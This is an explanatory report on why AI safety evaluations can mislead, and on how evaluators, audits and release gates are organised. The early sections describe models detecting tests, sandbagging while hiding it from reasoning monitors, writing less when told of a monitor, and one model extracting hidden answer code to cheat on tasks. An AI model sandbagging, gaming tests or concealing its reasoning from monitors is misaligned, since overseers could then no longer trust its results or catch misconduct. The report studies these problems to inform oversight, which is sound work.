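Models may notice more than they write, so *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 of them directly whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. There were 413 test transcripts and 333 real ones. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Given one transcript of each kind, a model that scored 0.89 would rate the test as more test-like about 89 percent of the time. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older ones.

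These scores measure how well a model recognises a test when asked. They do not show whether it would notice a test unprompted or act on what it noticed, and they assume that it answers honestly. Awareness may also matter less than it seems. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models' behaviour changes little when they say they are being tested. That conflicts with the 2025 result from Apollo and OpenAI, so the effect probably varies between models and tests. Evaluators can't tell from an awareness rate alone how far to discount a good result.

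A pass is weaker evidence of safety if unsafe models can recognise the test and behave well during it. Suppose that one model in ten is unsafe, that safe models always pass, and that the test catches 95 percent of unsafe models when they do not recognise it. If none of them recognise it, a pass lowers the chance that a model is unsafe from 10 percent to about 0.6 percent. If unsafe models recognise the test half the time and then behave well, 52.5 percent of them pass, and the chance after a pass is about 5.5 percent. If they recognise it 90 percent of the time, the chance is about 9 percent. A failure still shows that a model is unsafe, because safe models always pass in this example.

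Evaluators have three main responses:

- **More realistic tests.** OpenAI based its simulation of internal coding work on real tasks. When a judge model had to pick the real continuation over the simulated one, it chose the simulated one 42.6 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean it could not tell them apart. Astra still voiced awareness in 9.6 percent of tasks, compared with 2.8 percent for Sol. OpenAI then left out every task in which either model had done so, and Astra still had about 57 percent fewer serious flags. Voiced awareness therefore does not explain the improvement, but unvoiced awareness might.
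- **Changes to the model's internal signals.** Hua and colleagues trained a model in 2025 to behave differently when it recognised a test. By adjusting its internal signals, they made it behave during a test as it did with users. An outside evaluator can do this only with access to the model's internals.
- **Reporting awareness with the result.** Li and colleagues want evaluators to measure how recognisable each test is and publish that next to the score, so that readers of a safety case can judge how much weight the score deserves.

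### Deliberate underperformance

A model that recognises a capability test could also hide what it can do by deliberately scoring low, which is known as sandbagging. OpenAI instructed its models to sandbag to see whether it would notice. On 400 multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, Astra and Sol both lowered their accuracy from 84.8 to 68.9 percent. A drop that large could take a model below a capability threshold.

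OpenAI then also told the models to avoid detection, while a monitor read their visible reasoning for signs of sandbagging. The monitor caught nearly all of Sol's sandbagging on these questions but less than 11 percent of Astra's, and it caught none of Astra's on a set of programming tasks. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

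Astra did this on instruction, so the experiment is not evidence that it would do so unprompted. When OpenAI only mentioned the monitor, Astra did not conceal its underperformance on the same questions. The result still means that evaluators cannot rule out sandbagging just because Astra's reasoning shows no sign of it. Fine-tuning the model on correct answers is a more direct check because it may restore an ability the model was withholding, but few outside evaluators have the access to do it.

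### Reasoning that reveals less

Visible reasoning has been one of the best defences against these problems, because models have often written that they were cheating or that they suspected a test. According to Gizmodo, several OpenAI researchers, including chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote a 2025 paper that called visible reasoning a valuable but "fragile" way to watch AI agents. On the day of Astra's release, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that Astra's "monitorability" was lower than Sol's, meaning that an observer reading its reasoning is less able to detect misconduct.

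Astra has more control over its written reasoning than Sol or GPT-5.5, which is one reason for concern. OpenAI gave the models instructions about their reasoning, such as to avoid certain words or think about something unrelated to the question. In passages of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied 60.9 percent of the time, Sol 16.1 percent and GPT-5.5 1.7 percent.

Astra can also do more reasoning than Sol without writing it down. The AI Security Institute gave both models competition mathematics problems to answer without visible reasoning. Astra solved about half of the problems that take a person 31 minutes, while Sol reached that rate only on problems that take a person less than 4 minutes. The institute warned that Astra's result may be too high.

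A further experiment tested whether a model would reveal less if told it was being monitored. OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a decoy system, and a monitor that read only Astra's reasoning caught every successful attack. When OpenAI added a message saying that such a monitor was present, without asking Astra to evade it, Astra wrote much less and the monitor caught substantially fewer attacks. A monitor that could also see Astra's actions still caught all of them.

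In another test, Astra had to solve long mathematics problems secretly while doing programming work, and a monitor with the full record always noticed. OpenAI infers from this that Astra probably can't conceal misconduct that requires long reasoning. Sandbagging is harder to detect because it may need little reasoning and because a deliberate mistake looks much like an honest one.

Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses a "looped" design, which passes information through the same layers several times so that the model can do more computation before it writes a word. Safety experts told Fortune they feared other companies would take the technique further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard. OpenAI says it is quite confident that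 the design did not cause Astra's increased control over its reasoning, but it has not yet found the cause. It is also investigating monitors that read a model's internal signals. These would help outside evaluators only if the evaluators had access to those signals.

### Tests that are too easy or too few

A test stops being informative when models solve nearly all of its tasks. It becomes unreliable earlier, when only a few hard tasks separate the strongest models. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, has reached this point. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. Estimating it requires enough tasks on which the model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails.

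METR's time-horizon measure worked well on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a programming model from late 2025. METR estimated a time horizon of 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. Even the top of that range was low enough to support METR's view that the model was a low-risk improvement on earlier ones.

In June 2026 METR (2026) tried the same method on GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with that set-up. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate then depended on how METR scored such runs:

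| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | more than 270 hours | beyond what the tasks can measure reliably |

METR does not regard any of these figures as robust. None of the three rules is clearly right, because a run in which the model cheats doesn't show whether it could have solved the task honestly. Leaving the runs out removes all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks, which is why that range extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. The choice of rule also changes how Sol compares with its rivals. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the lowest figure puts Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude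 Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos.

METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI abilities. That inference is reasonable, but it relies on the developer's figures and assumes that Sol did not depart sharply from the trend.

Evaluators can respond by writing harder tasks, closing the loopholes that models exploit and publishing the result under each scoring rule, as METR did. Writing harder tasks is slow, and the new ones may soon become too easy for models, as Zero Energy did.

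### From the test to ordinary use

Even a well-made test may not predict what a model will do elsewhere. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure results apply much beyond the specific settings of the test.

Two tests of Astra illustrate his point. OpenAI gave models extremely hard hacking problems and placed a decoy system nearby that they could break into to steal an answer. At maximum effort, Sol made a substantial attack on the decoy in 55.4 percent of runs, and Astra never did. In the UK institute's supply-chain test, where the tempting targets were external software projects, Astra completed attacks far more often than Sol.

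Both tests measured whether a model stays within its assigned task when that task is very hard, but they ranked the two models in opposite order. OpenAI warns that its result is limited evidence about other tasks.

Behavior becomes harder to predict as the system being tested gets larger. Anka Reuel, a doctoral researcher at Stanford University who studies evaluation, told NPR that each step from a model to a complete system, and then to several interacting agents, adds sources of variation. Conrad Stosz, head of governance at Transluce, doubts that anyone can say in general whether current evaluations are sufficient. He said the answer depends partly on what people use the model for and who has access to it.

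The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, warns that a model's performance in tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky it will be in practice. It adds that dangerous abilities could go undetected as models get better at telling tests from real use and at exploiting loopholes.

### Which conclusions survive

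Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in an open statement that developers are losing the ability to evaluate models that believe nobody is watching. Stosz is less pessimistic and told NPR that evaluation results are still among the best evidence the industry has about its models' safety. Their views are compatible because these errors weaken some conclusions much more than others.

Test results are most reliable when they show that a model has a dangerous ability. If a model breaks into a well-defended network in 12 of 12 attempts, neither poor elicitation nor sandbagging can explain the result. Cheating or memorised answers might explain it, but testers can look for those in the run records.

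Observed misbehaviour is also informative, although testers have to ask whether the model believed its surroundings were real. METR found it encouraging that OpenAI had detected and reported Sol's cheating and concealment, and thought OpenAI would therefore probably also detect more serious tendencies, such as systematic attempts to gain power. But METR says it could become more worried if future models show far fewer faults, because they may have learned to evade detection. It thinks evaluators cannot check this through ordinary pre-release testing, because they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

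A claim that a model lacks an ability needs more support than a score well below the threshold. The score should also stay there when the model is given much more computing power and after it is fine-tuned.

The claim that a model will behave well in use is the least secure, but narrower versions of it can have good support. For example, Mallen told NPR that there is now fairly strong evidence that when current systems cheat on a task, they do not do so to pursue a long-term goal beyond it.

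Developers can make up for some of these weaknesses by combining tests with safeguards and monitoring. Suppose tests miss one danger in five and monitoring after release also misses one in five. If the two fail independently, only one danger in 25 gets past both, so a release gate that relied on tests alone would let through five times as many. But they may fail together if testers and monitors both depend on the model's visible reasoning and the model reveals less of it.

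Monitoring therefore works better when it uses evidence besides the model's reasoning. OpenAI monitors both Astra's reasoning and its actions whenever customers use it with tools. In a test where OpenAI told Astra to sabotage the company's systems secretly, Astra almost never evaded a specialised monitor with access to the full record. The company's regular monitoring system was less reliable because it sometimes failed to give an incident the top priority, which alerts the security team immediately.

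## Who chooses, pays and licenses the evaluator

Poor elicitation and a model's awareness that it is being tested can mislead even an evaluator with no stake in the result. Most evaluators have a stake, because the developer whose model they test usually chooses them, often pays them, and decides whether they get access to its next model.

### How an evaluator comes to depend on a developer

A developer that chooses its own evaluator can pick a lenient one. Even without being asked, evaluators may write favourable reports to win repeat business. Payment adds to the pressure. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) notes that many assessors are small organisations that can come to rely on regular contracts from a single AI company. The paper cites the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company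 Enron while auditing its books. When signs of fraud appeared, the firm ignored them to avoid upsetting a valuable client.

An evaluator who takes no money can still lose access. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* reports that researchers who probe models risk exclusion or legal threats, which has led to calls for a safe harbour, a promise that companies will not punish good-faith testing. Control over publication also matters, because evaluators earn a reputation for rigour by publishing tough findings. If the developer can block publication, the evaluator bears the consequences of its honesty without gaining that reputation.

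People also move between AI companies and evaluators. Koivula and Tlaie expect some assessors to come from AI companies, where they may still own shares they cannot yet sell. Others may hope to work for the company they are assessing.

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) grades auditors by who controls them. Self-review gets the lowest grade, and review by a second team under the same managers gets the next lowest. A separate organisation that the developer pays ranks higher, and most outside audits of algorithms are of this kind. The top grade requires someone other than the developer to appoint and pay the auditor, who must also have enforceable rights of access.

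The same paper identifies a non-financial form of dependence. If an auditor looks for faults using an AI model from the same family as the one under test, the two models may share blind spots. If each misses a given fault with probability p, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the chance that both miss it is p² + ρp(1 − p). When p is 10 percent, that chance is 1 percent if their errors are uncorrelated, but 5.5 percent if ρ is 0.5. An auditor with no financial tie to the developer could therefore still add little.

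A simple calculation shows when a financial tie would lead an auditor to lie. Suppose keeping a client is worth V to the auditor, and an honest but unwelcome report raises the chance of losing that client by d. Honesty then costs the auditor d × V on average. If a false report has a chance q of being discovered, and discovery would cost the auditor L, lying costs q × L on average. An auditor who cared only about money would report honestly when q × L is greater than d × V.

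If the client is worth $5 million and an unwelcome report loses it half the time, honesty costs the evaluator $2.5 million on average. If exposure would cost $10 million but happens only once in 20 cases, lying costs $500,000 on average. This is a worst case, because most evaluators also care about getting the answer right. A reform could bring d, the chance of losing the client, towards zero by having someone else choose the evaluator, or raise q, the chance of exposure, by having someone recheck the evaluator's work.

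### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly audit of their emissions. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues changed that arrangement in a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). The experiment is still the best causal evidence on how auditors' reports depend on who chooses and pays them.

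The sample was all 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat that had to submit this kind of audit, most of them textile factories. The researchers left 240 plants under the old system and assigned 233 at random to a new one with four parts:

- **Assignment.** The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- **Payment.** Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
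- **Rechecks.** Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- **A bonus for accuracy.** In the second year, the auditors whose readings came closest to the rechecks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

The old system produced very unreliable reports. Plants paid an average of 24,000 rupees for an audit that would have cost about 40,000 to do properly, so many auditors probably skipped some measurements. J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*, a summary by the economists' research network, gives the figures for particulates, a form of air pollution. Auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the legal limit, while the rechecks found that 59 percent did. Auditors placed nearly three-quarters of plants just under the limit,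 but the rechecks found only 19 percent in that range. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of audit readings falsely showed a plant as compliant.

The new system cut these false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more pollution at the plants that had not chosen or paid it, so better auditors do not explain the change. Some false reporting continued under the new system, where 39 percent of particulate readings fell just below the limit, compared with 14 percent in the rechecks.

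The factories also cut their pollution. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found average pollution 0.21 standard deviations lower among plants in the new system. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports a 28 percent fall. A few very dirty plants account for part of the 0.21 estimate, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the most extreme readings.

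The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the reductions came from the heaviest polluters. Those plants risked the most from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in more than 70 percent of cases when a reading exceeded ten times the limit, but in under 10 percent when it was less than one and a half times the limit.

The experiment cannot show which of the four parts caused the effect, because the treated plants got them as a package. Reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. They also think that the parts depend on one another. Without rechecks, for example, an auditor could take the higher fee and still misreport in the plant's favour. Two years may be too short to show whether auditors and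 recheckers would start to collude. In 2015 the regulator adopted random assignment across the state, using software that gives auditors and officials no say in the match.

### What carries over to AI

Duflo and colleagues think that auditors have poor incentives to tell the truth in every third-party audit market. In every such market they knew of in 2013, the audited party hired its auditor directly. They caution that the size of the effect may differ in other industries and countries.

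Gujarat's old system already had the safeguards that AI proposals most often include. The regulator certified audit teams and recertified them every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certificate. Nearly three in ten readings were still false. An AI scheme that licenses and rotates evaluators but lets developers choose and pay them would repeat the combination that failed in Gujarat.

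The fee also matters. Auditors in Gujarat could not do honest work at the going price, and an AI evaluator who gets four days for a test that needs 20 has a similar problem. Whoever assigns evaluators would have to set minimums for pay, time and access.

Measurement is harder to transfer to AI. Two technicians who sample the same chimney with the same instruments should get similar readings, so a recheck is a good stand-in for the truth. The result of an AI capability test depends on how well the tester can elicit the model's abilities. If a skilled evaluator finds a dangerous ability that a less skilled one misses, a bonus for agreement would penalize the better work. A recheck for AI would probably have to reward dangerous findings that a second team can reproduce, and it would need a preserved copy of the exact version the first team tested.

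AI also has far fewer developers and evaluators than Gujarat had plants and auditors, with 42 audit firms for several hundred plants in the first year. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, and few organisations can test them for any one kind of harm, so a random draw might include only two or three names. Learning how a developer works also takes time. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in industries where getting to know a client is expensive. That would fit AI, but a long relationship brings back some of the familiarity that random assignment is meant to prevent.

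The plants cleaned up because the regulator could shut them down. Making reports about AI models more honest would probably change developers' behaviour less if nobody could act on the reports.

### Boeing and PIP

Certification failed in different ways at an aircraft maker whose own staff did the certifying and at an implant maker that hired a licensed outside certifier.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does not have enough specialists to check every part of a new aircraft, so it authorises some of a manufacturer's employees to approve work on its behalf. At Boeing, the company paid and managed these engineers. During the certification of the 737 MAX, the FAA delegated much of the work to them, including the safety assessment that covered MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. A House committee found that in 2013 Boeing staff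 planned to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an older system, because presenting it as a new function could mean more certification work and pilot training. One of the engineers authorised to act for the FAA agreed to the plan.

Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In a 2016 internal survey, 39 percent of the authorised engineers who responded had reported undue pressure. In 2020 Congress gave the FAA more control over which company employees may act for it. Flying became much safer over decades when the FAA relied on such delegates, so delegation can work. It worked badly when the company had a strong commercial reason to avoid a finding and the regulator no longer knew enough to notice. Evaluators embedded in an AI company would at least have a different employer, but they could come under similar pressure.

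Under European law, manufacturers of medical devices choose a certifying company from those that governments have approved, and pay it. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants, chose TÜV Rheinland of Germany, which visited its factory eight times between 1998 and 2008. TÜV Rheinland announced every visit in advance, never examined PIP's business records and never had an implant tested. For years PIP had been filling most of its implants with cheap industrial silicone, which staff hid before the inspectors came. By the time French officials discovered the fraud in 2010, roughly 300,000 women around the world had received PIP implants.

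TÜV Rheinland said that PIP had deceived it too. The European Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that the law did not generally oblige certifiers to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine records unless they had evidence of a problem. A French appeal court nevertheless found the company negligent in 2021. European rules now require unannounced visits.

The PIP case complicates Koivula and Tlaie's argument for using the TÜV organisations as a model for AI. German entrepreneurs founded the first of them after a brewery's boiler exploded in 1865, and the inspections that followed earned wide trust. PIP's certifier came from that tradition and held a government licence, but the rules let it rely on what PIP chose to show it.

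### Ways to loosen the tie

The mildest remedies regulate conduct without changing who chooses the evaluator. Brundage and colleagues want public registers of conflicts of interest, a waiting period before staff move between an auditor and a company it audits, and limits on the other services an auditor may sell to a client. They do not want to exclude everyone with industry ties, since too few qualified people might remain. The AEF-1 standard requires evaluators to disclose financial dependence. Disclosure helps readers decide how far to trust a report but does little to change the auditor's incentives.

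Stronger proposals change who selects the evaluator, who pays, or both:

| Remedy | Who selects the evaluator | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Accreditation alone | The developer, from an approved list | The developer |
| Voluntary pooled fund | The fund | Developers and philanthropists, through the fund |
| Compulsory levy with assignment | A regulator | Developers, by law |
| Federal clearinghouse | The clearinghouse | Developers that opt in to a fee |
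| Federally funded research centre | The sponsoring agency | Taxpayers |
| Industry self-regulatory body | The body or its members, depending on its charter | Member companies |

Accreditation keeps out evaluators who lack the skill or security to do the work. That would be useful in a field where, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, auditors lack shared standards and tools. A draft bill from Anthropic provides for registered evaluators. But the threat of losing a licence deters an evaluator only if someone checks its work, which nobody did in Gujarat before the experiment.

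Koivula and Tlaie propose a pooled fund that would select and pay assessors. Each leading company would contribute 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, so a company that spent $20 billion would pay $10 million. They estimate that each company would contribute $10 million to $50 million, which they compare with the auditing fees of large American corporations. A nonprofit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society. Assessors would rotate between companies and could report interference through a protected channel.

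The plan's weakness is that companies would join by choice. Contributions rise with spending, so the fund would lose the most money if the largest developer left after a harsh report. A compulsory levy would remove that threat. The United States already applies part of this idea to company accounts. After Enron's collapse, Congress set up a nonprofit board that decides who may audit listed companies, investigates auditors and fines them. Listed companies pay for the board through a levy, but they still choose and pay their own auditors.

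The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) comes closest to the Gujarat design. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors, assign them to audits and collect an industry fee, so developers would neither choose nor directly pay their auditors. But the fee is opt-in, so a developer that expected a bad result could stay out unless the law or its customers gave it a reason to join. The memo recommends private auditors under federal oversight partly because recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened independent agencies. It cites *Loper Bright*, which ended the courts' deference to agencies' readings of unclear statutes, and *Slaughter*, a case about the president's power to dismiss the heads of agencies. A federal clearinghouse could face the same political pressure, so its independence would depend largely on how Congress appointed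 its leaders.

Federally funded research and development centres work for a sponsoring agency under long contracts. MITRE and RAND, two American nonprofits, each run several. Federal rules require these centres to be free of organisational conflicts of interest and give them access to sensitive government and company data that ordinary contractors do not get. Such a centre could test models without taking developers' money and keep specialists for years. But it would depend on its sponsor to renew its contract, and would still need the developer's consent, or a new law, to obtain an unreleased model.

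Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, may let AI companies set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. American brokers have funded such a body for decades, under the supervision of a federal commission. An AI version would have money and expertise from the start, but it would judge its own members, so its value would depend on whether an outside supervisor could overrule it.

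Even a well-funded and independent evaluator can be told to assess the wrong things. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), which sets out eight conditions for effective assessment, warns that a badly designed scheme could overlook the main sources of risk or protect AI companies more than the public. Its example is a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools. Lawmakers appear to have drawn the law's scope too narrowly to change much of what employers did.

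### Who selects the auditor under the new rules

In Illinois, frontier AI developers choose their own auditors. The state's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, is the first American law to require outside audits of these developers. The House passed it by 110 votes to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). It covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Each must retain an independent auditor for yearly audits beginning on 1 January 2028.

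The auditor must have technical expertise in frontier model safety. It checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act, assesses the developer's internal controls, and explains every deviation it finds, as the Act requires. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy with a summary and send it to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. These duties make it harder for the developer to conceal an unfavorable audit, although redactions could still hide much of what the auditor found.

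Two features limit what the audit can achieve. The Act requires a developer to write and comply with its own safety framework, including thresholds for dangerous abilities, so the auditor will partly be checking the company against its own rules. The penalties are also small. A developer that has no audit faces a fine of up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The first fine is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any company that the audit rule covers. Only the attorney general can sue. The state may charge developers fees to cover the cost of administering the Act, but it does not use them to choose or pay auditors.

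California's new laws concentrate on who may act as an auditor. Under SB 813, developers decide whether to use an officially designated verifier and which one to use. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the legislator who objected that evaluators sign contracts with the companies they judge, introduced AB 1405 in 2025. The version she introduced would require auditors to enrol with a state agency and let the public report misconduct by enrolled auditors. Under both designation and enrolment, a developer can still pick the most accommodating auditor on the resulting list.

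The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026, also lets the developer choose its evaluator. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a single page with four layers of control. A company is to monitor its models, keep an internal team to make sure the monitoring works, hire an independent external auditor, and appoint an independent board committee to receive reports from the team and the auditor.

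The last layer, taken from financial auditing, has some value because an auditor who reports to independent directors is less exposed to pressure from the managers whose work it criticises, though the directors still owe their loyalty to the company. The Accord is voluntary, and it suggests only that it may make sense "over time" to turn the commitments into law. It also has the companies meet regularly to set standards, which Crowell & Moring note may raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development.

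On 3 December, administration officials and the six companies set dates for carrying out the Accord, as CNA reported from a White House statement:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a process for its internal controls, including controls that keep models from entering digital systems in unexpected ways.
- By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies will also "aim" to have the board committee meet by then to review compliance.

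That gives a company four weeks to find an auditor if it has not already chosen one. Four weeks is a short time to negotiate deep access, and the deadline favours firms that already do business with the developer.

### When the evaluator depends on the government

The American centre, CAISI, shows how exposed a public evaluator can be to political pressure. Two former government officials said in November that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. The two spoke anonymously to protect current staff, and the White House did not respond to specific questions about the centre. Their claim is therefore less well documented than the centre's other troubles.

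The centre's director lost the job within days of starting in April 2026, and a successor resigned after a few months. The head of NIST, the centre's parent institute, is now also its acting director. A permanent director with a fixed term would risk less personally by refusing to soften a finding than an acting director whose other job the administration can end at will. The centre receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, and has lost staff.

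Critics fear that officials could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry, which is harder to check now that the centre has stopped publishing. If it still published, outsiders could compare its results with those of the British institute, which often tests the same models. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped nonpartisan experts would do this work. She co-wrote the federation's clearinghouse proposal, so she has an alternative to promote. Others think the new arrangement could help the centre, because being closer to the president could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money. The centre could gain funding and also come under political pressure, in which case the larger budget would pay for tests whose results the White House could keep private.

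## How a release gate works

An evaluator's report can delay a release only if a rule gives it that effect, however independent the evaluator is. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, objected to an early White House plan for this reason, arguing that a review that cannot affect the release is not meaningful oversight. A release gate is a rule that gives the review this effect. Its strictness depends on which models it covers, what counts as a release, who has to prove what, and what happens if the authority does not respond.

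### Which models a gate covers

Most proposals start with the amount of computing used in training, which a developer can estimate before training begins. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the US House of Representatives in July, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. Ten thousand chips that each performed 10¹⁵ operations a second would take about 116 days to reach that threshold. Anthropic (2026) proposes a lower threshold of 10²⁵, which the same chips would reach in under 12 days.

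LawAI, a legal research institute, considers a computing threshold an excellent first filter and recommends adding capability tests. It judges definitions by how well they track risk, how hard they are to evade, how clear they are and how easily officials can update them. A computing threshold is clear, but it tracks risk less well because better methods let developers reach the same capability with less computing. Anthropic also expects this, and suggests that a capability threshold may eventually make sense. The FRONTIER Act would let the responsible official raise the computing threshold but not lower it. If developers could train dangerous models with less computing than the threshold, covering those models would require a new law.

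Many drafts also set a minimum company size. Anthropic's proposal would cover a developer that earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The FRONTIER Act counts a developer as "large" only if it has both revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the previous three years. A start-up with no revenue that spent $2 billion a year on its first model would therefore meet Anthropic's size test but not the FRONTIER Act's.

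A gate can also be based on a model's measured abilities. In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary review of models with advanced hacking abilities. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that a classified test determines which models the review covers. The director of the National Security Agency sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, so no outsider can catch a mistake.

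A model's measured abilities indicate its danger better than the amount of computing used to train it, but someone has to test the model to find out whether it needs a full review. Developers also can't plan around a secret threshold. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, suggests that officials keep their detailed tests classified and publish a rough screen, like the encryption key lengths and processor speeds long used in export-control rules. The amount of computing used in training could serve as that screen.

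### What counts as a release

A model usually reaches the public in steps. The developer's staff use it first, then a few outside testers, then customers. In some cases the developer also publishes the trained parameters, or weights. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) identifies three points at which a government could require approval: training, access through the developer's servers, and publication of the weights. Publishing the weights should require the strongest evidence, because nobody can reverse it.

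Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. Access mainly for developing or evaluating the model does not count. A release gate needs this exception so that outsiders can test a model before approval. But a developer could exploit it by calling thousands of early customers "testers", so the authority would have to check how those customers were using the model.

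The bill's definition of deployment also leaves out the developer's internal use. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) doubted that licensing deployment alone would be enough, because someone could steal or leak a model before deployment, or the developer might never release it widely and instead use it to create products or inventions. *Certified Safe* (2024), a blueprint based on how American regulators certify aircraft, therefore requires approval before training starts. It still lists unsanctioned deployment, including internal use, among its major challenges. Approval before training must also rest on less evidence, because the model cannot be tested yet.

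### What the developer must show

*Certified Safe* proposes the following procedure:

1. Before training, the developer describes the model, gives a timetable, estimates how its abilities will develop and shows that the agreed security measures are in place.
2. During training, the regulator lists the requirements for release, and the developer plans experiments to show that the model meets each one.
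3. After training, the developer carries out the experiments and the regulator verifies the results.
4. If the model meets every requirement, the regulator issues a document that sets out how the developer may deploy it and which safety measures must continue.

The requirements are fixed before the results are in, so neither side can change what counts as passing after seeing the results. The hard part is writing a complete list of requirements and finding reliable experiments to test them, both of which the blueprint lists as challenges.

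*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a more gradual approach. Developers would first share the results of their own tests. Later, independent bodies would also run tests, with special access to the model, perhaps including its weights. If the results did not show acceptable safety, the regulator could require more tests, stronger safeguards or further training rather than refuse release outright.

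The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. It consists of two duties, producing the evidence and persuading the decision-maker, which a law can assign to different parties. The developer is the natural party to produce the evidence, since it holds the model and the records. Who should bear the duty of persuasion is more contentious. Inconclusive evidence blocks release if the developer must show that the model is safe enough, but allows it if the authority must show that the model is dangerous.

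This choice matters for AI because tests often leave doubt, especially about whether a model lacks a dangerous ability. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that safety cases cannot rule out unknown risks and may create a false sense of safety. A developer could fully meet its burden of proof and still have addressed only the dangers someone had thought of.

The authority also needs a standard for deciding whether a model is safe enough to release. It could use the one in the FRONTIER Act, a bill under which licensed verifiers would apply the standard when assessing the largest developers. They would weigh a model's expected benefits against its catastrophic risk, taking account of the likelihood and size of each. Catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable risk that the model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than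 $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

A balancing test may favour developers, since they can document the expected benefits of a model much more easily than anyone can estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened. The alternative is a fixed limit on risk. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft bill that lets the government act only against a foreseeable, near-term risk above the same two figures. The risk must also come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control. A fixed limit is simpler, but it could block a model that would save far more people than it endangered.

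A standard should also specify what the model is compared with. The FRONTIER Act disregards information that the public can already get in a substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. A developer therefore could not defend a dangerous answer by pointing out that a competitor's model gives it too.

### Deadlines, silence and appeals

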